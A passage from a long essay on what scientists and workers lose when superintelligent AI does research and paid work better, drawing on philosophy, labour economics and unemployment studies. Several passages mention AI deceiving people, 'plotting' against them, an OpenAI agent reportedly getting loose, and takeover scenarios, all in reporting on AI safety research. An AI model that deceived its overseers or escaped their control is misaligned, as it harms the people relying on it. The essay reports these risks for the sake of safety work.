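She remains fully confident that cures are worth having, but not that anyone will need her part in them. Scheffler's argument applies most to the last row. He thinks people join traditions partly to keep what they value alive beyond their own lifetimes, and come to see themselves as its custodians. If everyone born after her leaves biology to machines, she still has descendants and patients, but nobody to pass the tradition on to.

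Perhaps a mathematician could hand her subject on to the machines. In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether people facing extinction would be consoled if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared. He thinks they might be, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to theirs, but he doubts that this would be as good as the survival of humanity. He says a person with friends who will outlive her can think of the future as a party she had to leave early, rather than a gathering of strangers. AI models learned their mathematics from people's papers, so a mathematician has some grounds for calling them her pupils. They may be good enough heirs if she cares only that somebody goes on finding things out, but if she wants people to go on talking about the mathematics she loved, she needs other people to love it too.

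### Gowers's pandemic

Mathematicians might leave no legacy if people stop becoming experts. Gowers asks readers to imagine a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. Every book and paper would survive, but nobody left could make sense of them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He then imagines a world with AI in which people no longer want to put in the years of effort needed to become experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be vastly larger but have no community that understands it. Almost all of mathematics would be like the areas that survive only in old papers nobody reads.

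If people stay in a field for 40 years, its size settles at 40 times the number who join each year. A field that recruits five people a year has about 200 members. If it recruits only one a year, it shrinks to 40, and if it recruits one every ten years, it shrinks to four. The decline is slow because older members stay on, but nobody can reverse it quickly.

Jimenez and colleagues worry about something similar, which economists call knowledge collapse. If AI gives people less reason to acquire expertise, society may lose the human knowledge that deeper progress requires. A professor writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) gives the example of the mathematics that let MRI scanners build images from far fewer measurements, which took people with a deep understanding of several fields. But under superintelligence, machines could make such advances themselves, so the loss would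 mainly affect people who wanted to understand. In a postscript written the day after the October release, the Oxford web essay *Mathematics and AI* (2026) argues that the danger is to "the human infrastructure that we have built for understanding mathematics", not to mathematical truth.

Many mathematicians draw the opposite conclusion, that teaching and interpretation now matter more. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT had made this case in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), a paper dated the day before the release. They expect the profession to move from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records towards looking after a shared body of understanding, and they would hire people partly on their talks, discussions and mentoring. Duminil-Copin has come round to a similar view. He told the Guardian, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, that anyone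 would cry when their house was destroyed but could still build another just as beautiful. He sees a chance for mathematicians to go back to spreading knowledge among other scientists, teachers and the public.

They would have plenty to do at first. In the same article Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says the ideas are hard to find in the AI proofs she has examined. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney compares two results that Alpöge obtained with AI. The first, in July, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It showed mathematicians that they had been thinking about the problem in the wrong way, and they quickly absorbed it. The second, a month later, was a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of plus and minus ones with a special balance. It gave no hint of how anyone could have found it. It will join the tradition,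 as the counterexample already has, only if somebody works out the idea.

Gowers suggests that future mathematicians might choose something from the many results machines produce and write a book that makes it a pleasure to learn. He then asks why a later version of ChatGPT couldn't chat with each reader about their tastes and write the ideal textbook for them. The only good answer he sees is that mathematics would stop being something people do together. He adds that a benign AI might solve this by deliberately teaching many people the same topics so that they could discuss them, though he finds an AI with that much social influence worrying for other reasons.

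His objection defeats the idea that people will always be the best explainers, but it is less damaging to the idea that people can leave a legacy by keeping a field alive. A machine may write a better book, but it can't be one of the field's 200 people. A teacher who brings one extra student a year into a field that size adds about 40 members over 40 years. Machines could have recruited those students instead, but only if the students wanted to learn from machines. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes how much the circumstances of science have changed. Fermat practised law, Newton ran the Royal Mint and Lavoisier collected taxes, but they all valued a community of peers, as Archimedes did.

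### What the papers leave out

Gowers's pandemic would be less disastrous if people could relearn a subject from its literature alone. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that they often can't. Scientists and craftsmen follow some rules that they can't state, and so can't write down. An apprentice learns these rules by watching and copying a master, who may not know she follows them. Polanyi had seen a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. He concluded that an art is lost if nobody practises it for a generation.

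In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins found evidence for this in British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded using only written instructions. Those that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built a working laser, and talking to a go-between who hadn't built one was not enough.

Polanyi saw science as a tradition as well as a body of results, and thought beginners have to trust it before they can judge it. At the Nobel banquet in 1963, the physicist Eugene Wigner, his former doctoral student, credited him with an idea of what science is and when it can begin, rather than with any particular discovery. A teacher can pass on such an idea even if a machine would have found all her results.

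Polanyi doesn't show that only people can pass on such skills. A superintelligent machine with good cameras could watch the biologist at her bench, see how she tells by eye that a culture is unhealthy, and coach her students better than she does. But the students would learn her skill without the example of a person who had devoted her life to it, and some people take up a subject because they want to become like somebody.

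A schoolteacher's main legacy may be her influence on her pupils. One who taught biology to 100 new pupils a year for 30 years would teach 3,000 people. Even if none of them ever published a paper, some might become nurses and some might show their children what lives in a pond, though others would forget everything. She never tried to add to the scientific literature, so she would lose nothing when machines discovered things first. She could lose her legacy only if pupils no longer wanted a human teacher.

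People can also preserve a skill when they have no practical need for what it produces. Carpenters have rebuilt the main shrine at Ise, in Japan, roughly every twenty years since the seventh century, with some interruptions, and the next rebuilding is due in 2033. The old buildings could last longer with repairs, but rebuilding them lets each generation of carpenters learn from the one before. Biologists could likewise teach bench skills by repeating classic experiments. Some people might want to keep those skills as a safeguard against depending on machines, though the carpenters at Ise preserve theirs without that reason.

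### How much most scientists ever left

Most scientific papers are cited at least once, which is some evidence against the sceptical view that most scientists were never going to have a legacy for machines to take away. In *Nature* in 2017, Richard Van Noorden reported that about 21% of the 39 million papers published since 1900 in one large database had no recorded citations. For papers from 2006, the share was only about 4% in biomedicine, 8% in chemistry and 11% in physics. In 1990, *Science* had reported that 55% of papers from the early 1980s received no citation within five years, but that figure was misleading because it included letters, editorials and meeting abstracts.

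The Nobel laureate Oliver Smithies used to tell students that nobody had ever cited his 1953 paper on measuring osmotic pressure, but Van Noorden found nine citations in the decade after it appeared. Scientists can evidently be too gloomy about whether their work is cited. A sceptic can fairly reply that nine citations in a decade are not much of a legacy, and that some citations come from authors citing themselves.

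Even so, the hope of a named result had some basis. A young biologist in 2010 had a small chance of making a discovery that textbooks would mention for a century, and that chance helped to keep some people in research. If machines make every discovery first, nobody has that chance. This is a loss even for scientists who would never have made such a discovery, just as cancelling a lottery draw takes something from people whose tickets would not have won.

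Many scientists never expected to make a major discovery, and were content to do sound work in a tradition that needed many such people. They refereed papers, repaired instruments and trained students, and most of this left no trace in citation counts. Few visitors to the shrine at Ise could name a carpenter from any earlier rebuilding, but each carpenter helped keep the craft alive. The biologist can help keep her field alive in the same way, though the field may not need her as it needed earlier scientists. It needed them because nobody could tell in advance which of them would find something important. Once machines make the discoveries, it will need ordinary scientists only if people want there to be human biologists, and she can't decide that for later generations.

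## Fear of the future

People might want human biologists because they are afraid of what would happen without any. Fear has always been a common reason for doing science, and people study earthquakes and epidemics largely because they dread them. Superintelligence could deal with many such dangers, but it could also be dangerous itself. Even if the machines are safe, people may be unable to tell for years.

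### Three things to be afraid of

Someone who fears *the machines* thinks they will make mistakes nobody notices, or pursue goals of their own. Someone who fears *dependence* thinks that even if the machines work perfectly, people will gradually become unable to explain, check or decide anything without them. Someone who fears *being left behind* worries that other people may keep up with the machines and she may not.

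Suppose the machine answers the biologist that the nerve cells can't clear away a certain protein, and also proposes a drug that helps them do it. If she fears the machines, she will try to catch this one making a mistake or deceiving her. She might test the drug in ways the machine didn't suggest, or stop studying cells and study the machine instead. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) lists the questions Tsimerman has taken up out of the same fear: what AI systems are doing, how to make them get along with each other and with people, and how to prove that they aren't plotting.

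A scientist who fears dependence will accept a drug that a machine discovered and try to learn why it works, so that somebody could carry on without the machine. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that when several AI agents share the work of a research project, the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. A scientist who did only that for twenty years might no longer know enough to supervise.

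A scientist who fears being left behind will learn to use the machines before her colleagues do, or move to a subject that the machines handle badly. In 2014 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg compared people in his field to "action heroes outracing a fireball", because they keep moving on to whatever computers can't yet do. That comparison was more encouraging when computers improved slowly. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious about the future because they are less established. Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he doesn't want to prepare them for a career that may not exist.

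The fear of falling behind can make dependence on machines worse. A laboratory that hands every step to a machine keeps up with its rivals, but its staff forget how to do the work themselves. Each rival has the same reason to hand over its own work.

### Heidari and Mohseni's case for human science

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026) gives the fullest argument for continuing to do science. Hoda Heidari, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher there, ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people should use the oracle's vaccines and proofs. But nobody would know why a vaccine worked or be able to continue the research if the oracle stopped answering.

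They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold as the models improve. They make no assumption about whether AI shares human values.

In their view one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends and values. People understand a claim in this sense if they can explain it, challenge it and reject it if necessary, and if they keep the skills to do so without relying wholly on one AI system. The understanding is collective because no single scientist grasps everything, though for each part there must be some people who do. It is durable only if every generation passes its skills on to the next. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about it:

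1. The *intrinsic* reason is that understanding is worth having for itself.
2. The *instrumental* reason is that people who understand can foresee, notice and correct failures, including failures of the machines.
3. The reason from *self-determination* is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

*Why People Might Still Do Science, and Find Life Meaningful, When Machines Do It Better* gives an instrumental reason to keep doing science, which responds to fear of the machines, and a reason from self-determination, which responds to fear of dependence. It does not include fear of being left behind among its reasons, but it proposes weakening one cause of that fear. It argues that researchers can't put understanding first while institutions reward speed and numbers of papers, and that universities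 should give more credit for mentoring, textbooks and review articles.

Their test for handing a task to AI has two parts. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims for itself, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean must stay with people who are accountable for them. They apply the test to each stage of research.

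| Stage | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses, gives reasons and can refuse the suggestions |
| Choosing a method | Propose and criticise methods | Researchers adopt a method only once they can judge whether it fits |
| Carrying it out | Tasks that don't carry the understanding, such as finding papers for a review | Beginners do the work themselves until they are competent |
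| Checking | Most of it, including finding errors | Researchers understand any correction that changes a result |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | Researchers make the final judgment, and a named author answers for it |
| Refereeing | Check statistics, code and references | A human referee assesses the central argument |

Heidari and Mohseni admit that nobody can see whether a scientist interpreted her data before or after asking a machine. So where they can, they rely on examinations, talks and replies to referees, in which she has to defend the work without help. This would work better than disclosure when a laboratory hides its use of AI, because an examiner can test whether she understands the result without knowing how she got it.

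They also disclose their own use of AI. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft herself. She took the wording of the two-part test, and of the definition of the understanding it protects, from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. That is acceptable by their standard as long as she can defend the wording, and the paper suggests that she can.

### Results that nobody understands yet

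Heidari and Mohseni call a finding *verified* if someone has checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof-checking. It is *understood* if, in addition, members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is verified and, so far, hardly understood. They propose four rules for such results:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
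- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of understanding such results, and universities give credit for it.
- That work begins with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that bear on what people should pursue.

The last rule matters more as the machines get faster. Suppose they verify 1,000 results in the first year and twice as many each year after that, while people can come to understand 200 a year. After one year, people understand 20% of the results. After five years, the machines have verified 31,000 results and people understand 1,000 of them, or about 3%, so people would have to choose carefully which results to study.

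A critic might say that people die because human-led research is slower, and that medicine already uses treatments nobody fully understands. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern what scientists may record as understood, and leave doctors free to use what works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it worked, and they still use lithium without one. So the biologist's families could have the drug as soon as trials showed that it worked, and she could explain it afterwards. But people who use what nobody understands lose some ability to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme, Heidari and Mohseni say, humanity's survival depends on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on.

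They also allow researchers to hand the whole investigation to AI if a faster result would save many lives, provided that the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, the researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority later. They concede that their approach still slows discovery somewhat, since money spent on understanding old results can't go towards finding new ones. The slowdown should be greatest while people are still useful for discovery. Once a machine answers questions overnight, the biologist's five years of trying to understand hardly delay anyone's treatment.

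Another objection is that an AI which knew human values perfectly might as well choose the research questions. Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise, but argue that people form their values partly by deliberating, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. They say that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the voters.

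This is a good reason for people to keep making the decisions, but a weaker reason for them to keep doing research. Voters choose governments without having studied political science, and the public could decide which diseases to tackle first and leave the experiments to machines. Heidari and Mohseni would answer that somebody has to understand the options well enough to contest them. That is probably true, but a few hundred people in each field might be enough, and many more than that do research now.

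They concede that the instrumental reason would weigh less if people solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the ends people intend, and could verify that they had. The intrinsic reason and the one from self-determination would weigh the same. Verification is a demanding condition, because they want a check that doesn't rest wholly on the systems under examination.

A machine might offer a formal proof that it behaves well, and other programs could check it, as they checked the Riemann proof. But there is no agreed statement of what it means for a system not to be plotting against people, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says. Someone would have to judge whether a proposed statement captured what people were afraid of, and that may be the part of safety research where people are needed longest.

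### Tsimerman after the medal

According to Globes, after the ceremony in July somebody asked the four new Fields medallists what they would do next. One planned to go on with differential equations, one wanted to try out AI, and one had no idea. The fourth, Tsimerman, said he was about to join OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI the next day that he was trying to direct as many people as he could into AI safety "because I have some publicity on me now."

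Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports a prizewinning mathematician's reasons for joining OpenAI, taken from an interview with New Scientist. He had waited for years to see whether the technology would become as serious as some researchers claimed. Then he used it and saw it solve problems that he might have worked on himself. There had also been security incidents, including one just before the congress in which an OpenAI agent got loose. He thinks AI could endanger humanity's existence unless people keep it under control. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper that sorted the ways this could happen, to make the danger concrete enough for people to prepare for it. In one scenario, machines that are merely indifferent to people crowd out food production.

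Tsimerman describes current safety practice as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He would rather have tests in which a model can't carry out certain operations until other conditions hold, though he says this is much easier to say than to do. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he thinks the best place for him to work on the problem is inside an AI laboratory.

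By September he had changed his plans. He and Andrew Critch of Berkeley founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which is due to begin its first research semester in January. He did this instead of going to OpenAI, according to Jackson's interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, whose title quotes him as being afraid for "our safety". *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he had taken leave from his university to work there. The institute has $10 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester to work with the people who build the most advanced models.

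Fear clearly gave Tsimerman something to do when his old work seemed to be ending, but it probably wasn't his only motive. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he gave up mathematics contests as a teenager after a perfect score, because he had nothing left to win. He then spent two years obsessed with the Fields Medal and dropped side projects he enjoyed to pursue it. He might have needed a new aim in 2026 even if AI had stopped improving. AI safety suits such a person well, since it is a hard unsolved problem with a deadline, and this time other people have a stake in whether somebody succeeds. He was also sad. Twyman quotes him saying "I'm definitely grieving" on a podcast recorded ten days after the award.

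In 2024 the physicist Mike Winer left a promising career to join the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley with eight employees. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times report, describes a visiting statistician telling Winer that AI was solving in hours problems the statistician had expected to work on for years. Winer said that he had been through this too and that it hurts one's pride, but that he worried much more about a future in which he and everyone he knew died.

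### How long a fear can last

Fear of the future gives scientists back much of the sense of purpose that machines take away. If Winer is right, people urgently need what he is trying to find, and it matters whether he finds it in time. He eats three meals a day at the office and wakes up with unfinished equations in his head.

Fear of the future can also do a lot of harm. Antena 3 reports that some people in the AI safety movement are putting off having children, have stopped saving for retirement, or neglect health problems that they expect AI to cure soon. It also reports that professional forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, and that some outsiders see the Berkeley community as an echo chamber. Even a 1% chance would justify a great deal of research, but it would hardly be a reason to neglect a health problem.

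When fear is the reason for doing research, the better the research goes, the sooner that reason disappears. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to build the atomic bomb because he was afraid that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. Most of his colleagues stayed. He later wrote that the reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Rotblat turned to medical physics and, now afraid of the weapon he had helped develop, spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against it.

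Someone who lives for AI safety will face Rotblat's choice if the work succeeds. She may face it sooner if machines become better at safety research than she is, because her contribution will then shrink like any other researcher's. She might catch herself hoping that the danger lasts a little longer, which is a sign that the work has started to serve her need for a purpose.

Fear of dependence on machines has no end point, because every generation can lose what the last one knew. But the remedy may be small. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching its students to navigate by the stars, some years after dropping the subject, because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The students got a few hours of lessons, and the navy kept using satellite navigation. A society that feared losing its machines might likewise want enough biologists to restart the field without them, and expect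 everyone else to know only the basics.

The fear of being left behind lasts as long as people have jobs to lose and colleagues to be compared with. It is the least promising of the three as something to live for, because it gives a person no reason to care about one subject more than another. Someone driven by it picks whatever subject machines currently do badly, and has to choose again every year.

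### Motives that press on people

Whether a fear is good for the person who has it may depend less on what she fears than on how she relates to the fear. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, arranges motives by how far a person endorses them as her own. (Heidari and Mohseni use "self-determination" in a separate, political sense.) At one end, she acts for a reward or to escape a punishment. Next come internal pressures, such as guilt, shame or the need to prove herself. Then she acts because she thinks the goal is important, and at the far end because she enjoys the activity.

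Fear can take most of these forms. A biologist who studies AI because she would otherwise lose her job is avoiding a punishment. If she does it because she would despise herself for standing by, the pressure is internal. If she does it because she thinks people's lives are worth protecting and studying AI is a sensible way to protect them, she endorses the motive, even though she is still afraid.

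The best evidence comes from students. In 2021 Joshua Howard and colleagues combined 344 samples, with more than 223,000 participants. Students who enjoyed their studies tended to do well and feel well, and those who thought their studies important were especially likely to persist. Students driven by guilt or pride also tended to persist, but were more distressed. Those who worked for rewards or to avoid punishment did not persist more, and felt worse. So pressure can keep people working, at least for a time, but it seems to harm their well-being.

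Netta Weinstein and Ryan tested a situation closer to the safety researcher's in 2010. In one experiment, some people chose how much money to give another participant, while others had to give an amount set for them. Those who gave more felt better for it only if they had made the choice. None of these studies followed anyone who thought the world might end, and most of the other evidence is correlational, so unhappy people may just be more inclined to describe their motives as pressure.

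Fear has a further drawback even for someone who endorses it. In 1997 Andrew Elliot, Kennon Sheldon and Marcy Church found that students whose personal goals were mostly about avoiding something had lower well-being over a term than students who were trying to achieve something. This may be because it is hard to notice progress towards preventing something. A safety researcher can partly get round this by choosing a positive goal within the larger one, such as finding a method that others can use. Tsimerman, for example, hopes to prove things about AI systems, and he would know if he had succeeded.

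### Whether this is only responsibility

Tsimerman seems to think that his position gives him a duty, judging by his remark about using his publicity, but "fear" isn't just a dramatic word for responsibility. In a storm, a passenger may be terrified without being responsible for the aeroplane, while the pilot is responsible for everyone on board and may not be afraid. Someone who is only afraid of being left behind isn't taking responsibility for anybody else, unless her family depends on her salary.

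In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people often find out what they value by imagining its loss, and that fear can therefore show them what they are responsible for. If he is right, the responsibility can outlast the fear. Lift inspectors, for example, check the cables every year without dreading a fall, and it would be worrying if they stopped because nothing had gone wrong.

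Heidari and Mohseni give scientists a job rather like the inspector's. They assume that the machine is better at the work, but they still want a named person to answer for each question and each conclusion. If she never had good reason to refuse what the machine proposed, she would only be adding her signature. They therefore insist that she have real authority to reject a proposal and explain publicly why. After superintelligence she would rarely have grounds to reject a finding, but she could still have grounds to object to how someone meant to use it.

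The families might also want a person to answer for their treatment, someone who could explain why it works and what it might do to their children, and who would face them if it failed. The biologist could take on that role without being afraid of anything, and to do it honestly she would have to understand the nerve cells.

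## What people lose when their paid work is not needed

A biologist who explained a treatment to families and answered for its failures would be doing a job, and somebody might pay her for it. Most people work outside research, and they could lose their jobs too. Psychologists and economists have studied people without work for about a century. Nobody has ever lived in a society that needed no human work, so these studies are the nearest thing to evidence about one.

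### What a machine's price does to a wage

A person's *marginal economic contribution* is the extra output the economy gets from her work, compared with what it would produce if she stayed at home. In a competitive market her pay tends towards the value of that extra output. It is natural to expect superintelligence to push both to zero. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that it would not, even if machines could do every kind of valuable work. Computing power is limited, so each hour of human work frees some of it for another use, and an employer will pay up to the value of what the hour frees. (He has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since 2025.)

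Suppose a machine would need 20 units of computing power to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour, and each unit could produce $2 worth of goods doing something else. Hiring her frees those units to produce $40 worth of other goods, so nobody will pay her more than $40 an hour. If she has been earning $60 because no machine could do her job, her pay falls by at least a third when one can. If better software needs only 5 units, the most anyone will pay her drops to $10.

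Now imagine a town with 100 such bookkeepers, each earning $40 an hour, in which the amount of computing power keeps growing.

| Units of computing power | Hourly pay of all workers | Hourly income from computing | Workers' share | Fall in output if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 20,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 200,000 | $4,000 | $400,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

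Each bookkeeper's marginal contribution is $40 an hour in every row, but it matters less and less to the town. In Restrepo's model, the workers' share of income eventually goes to zero. He ends by observing that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas in the economy he describes "we would not be missed."

The same ceiling applies to research. If OpenAI can produce a proof for less than $2,000, as the company said of its August results, someone who wants only the proof has no reason to pay a mathematician more. In older theories of growth, the speed of technical progress depends on the number of researchers, but in Restrepo's model it comes to depend on computing power, and progress can continue even if the population shrinks.

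He also doesn't expect machines to take every job. He divides work into *bottlenecks*, such as producing energy and advancing science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. They may leave some supplementary work to people, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. He suggests that academic economics may belong in this group. Some people could then keep familiar jobs, but their pay would have to stay below the ceiling, or machines would take the work.

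Restrepo's conclusion depends on machines being able to do physical work at a reasonable cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning is easier for machines than the movement and handling that any toddler can manage. If physical tasks stay expensive to automate, people keep a positive share of income however much computing power grows, although machines may do all the thinking. The economy would still need plumbers. The biologist might keep her job too, but only to carry out experiments that a machine had designed.

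In Restrepo's model, workers as a group also end up earning at least as much as before, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. He admits that this argument fails if the zone has to bid against the machines for something scarce, such as land. Still, it shows how a society could pay everyone well, through wages or a share in the computing, without needing their work.

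### Keynes and the charwoman

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published at the start of the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. People would no longer have to struggle to survive, and their "permanent problem" would be how to live well. Keynes dreaded this change because evolution had shaped people for the struggle, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He thought people long for leisure only until they get it, and he quoted an epitaph that an old charwoman wrote for herself, looking forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever".

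Keynes offered little evidence that people would struggle with leisure. He pointed to the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean and could find nothing better to do, and to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed at leisure "disastrously". But the wives may have suffered less from leisure than from a society that kept them out of most professions. As a remedy, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

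The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted never came. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, published by Project Syndicate, says that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. So Keynes's fear about how people would cope with so much leisure has never been tested on a whole population.

Keynes thought people might be glad to lose some of their sense of purpose. The "purposive" man, he wrote, doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on for ever. He hoped that rich societies would honour people who could enjoy the present day. He added that it would still be reasonable to work for other people's benefit after it had stopped being reasonable to work for one's own. People will have something useful to do as long as anyone is poor or ill and machines can't yet help them.

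### Marienthal

In the early 1930s, a team of researchers from Vienna studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had depended on a single factory. The factory closed in the Depression, leaving most residents with free time but little money. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the study in 1933. The residents did not benefit from the extra time. They borrowed fewer library books, though they had many more hours for reading. The researchers timed people walking along the main street and found that the men walked slowly and often stopped. The women, who still had homes to run, kept more of their routine.

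The library loans are discouraging for anyone who hopes that people without jobs will turn to science for pleasure. But the villagers were also poor and anxious, and it is hard to tell how much this contributed to their listlessness. One former factory worker told the researchers that she longed to go back and that "it's not only for the money".

Jahoda later argued that a job meets needs besides the need for income. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, list the five that psychologists now measure:

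- a structure for the day
- regular activity
- contact with people outside the family
- a part in a collective purpose
- a recognised place in society

Jahoda's theory says that people rarely get all five benefits of paid work from anywhere else. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's 2009 meta-analysis of several hundred studies found that unemployed people have worse mental health on average. Their mental health also tended to get worse when they lost a job and better when they found one, so the difference doesn't exist only because unhappy people are more likely to be out of work. Unemployment harmed men more than women, and manual workers more than office workers. The harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that some of it comes from losing money and security. Sharing what the machines produced generously would remove that part.

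### Becoming a pensioner

People who go from unemployment to retirement have no job before or after. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) uses this to separate the loss of standing from the other losses. It draws on answers from 1984 to 2009 in a German survey that interviews the same people year after year. Employed people's satisfaction with life stayed about the same on average when they retired, while that of long-term unemployed people rose. The rise was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds gain, according to a journalist's summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014).

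When an unemployed person retires, she does not immediately gain company, routine or usefulness, but other people stop expecting her to work. Hetschko and colleagues argue that society expects people of working age to work, so an unemployed person fails to meet a standard she probably shares. In a column for VoxEU, they report that retiring returned unemployed people's life satisfaction to its level before their last spell of unemployment. They conclude that the loss of identity from failing to meet this standard accounts for most of unemployment's lasting psychological harm.

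Retirement also means that people no longer have to apply for jobs, receive rejections, or persuade an official that they are trying. According to the journalist's summary, some of the unhappiness comes from hope, since people who expect to find work keep being disappointed. Still, Hetschko and colleagues found that the rise was even larger when people had not chosen to retire, which makes it less likely that they retired because they already felt better. It was also larger for men than for women, as one would expect if society judges men more harshly for not working.

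The people who retired from jobs may be more relevant to a world without work. They gave up a routine, colleagues and a useful role all at once, and on average were no less satisfied. But they had careers to look back on, which a 25-year-old whose work had never been needed would not have, even if the government classified her as retired.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) write in *Happiness, Work, and Identity* that unemployment lowers people's life satisfaction but mostly leaves their day-to-day feelings unchanged. An unemployed person can enjoy her afternoon as much as anyone and still judge that her life is going badly. That judgement seems closer to a loss of meaning than of pleasure, although a question about satisfaction does not measure either exactly.

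### Work against cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compares work with money directly in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. The researchers divided the refugees at random, by neighbourhood, into three groups for eight weeks. One group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering a short weekly survey. Another earned the same amount, on average, by working three days a week. They walked round their block four times each working day and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The control group got 50 taka a week for the survey.

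Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar things into one index. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash by 0.06, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. Work also made people ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. Cash did improve life satisfaction, but hardly anything else. Afterwards the researchers offered the workers one more week. By the paper's detailed results, about 70% were willing to do it for nothing, and 55% preferred it to an easy survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee's savings. (The abstract gives 66% as the share willing to forgo cash.)

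Keynes might have been pleased that seven or eight hours of work a week made such a difference. But the refugees had almost nothing to do, many had lost relatives to violence, and 78% met the threshold for depression when the study began. People with hobbies, gardens and safe homes would probably gain less from a dull job.

The experiment also provides some evidence about why work helped. Some workers received a calendar of their shifts, while others learned their shifts week by week. The calendar made no difference, so a more predictable schedule did not seem to help. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who got cash, and the extra conversations took place on days off. The two groups spent their time in much the same way, and people who had been idlest gained no more from work than others.

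The clearest change was that people who worked ranked their own value to their family higher, while people who got cash ranked it, if anything, slightly lower. Men accounted for nearly all of the difference. They ranked themselves higher after working and lower after receiving cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The money was the same, so men seem to have needed to earn it to feel they were providing for their families. Hussam and colleagues warn that they did not vary most of these features at random, so this explanation is less certain than the effect of work itself.

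The researchers had told the workers that charities would use their records to improve services in the camps. This may have mattered, although the workers' ranking in their community rose much less than their ranking in their family. If a government invented tasks for people after superintelligence, it could hardly say the same honestly, because a machine could count the neighbours better.

### The job guarantee

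About ninety years after Marienthal lost its jobs, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Participants could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise, which renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Everyone who received a job offer after the preparatory training accepted it.

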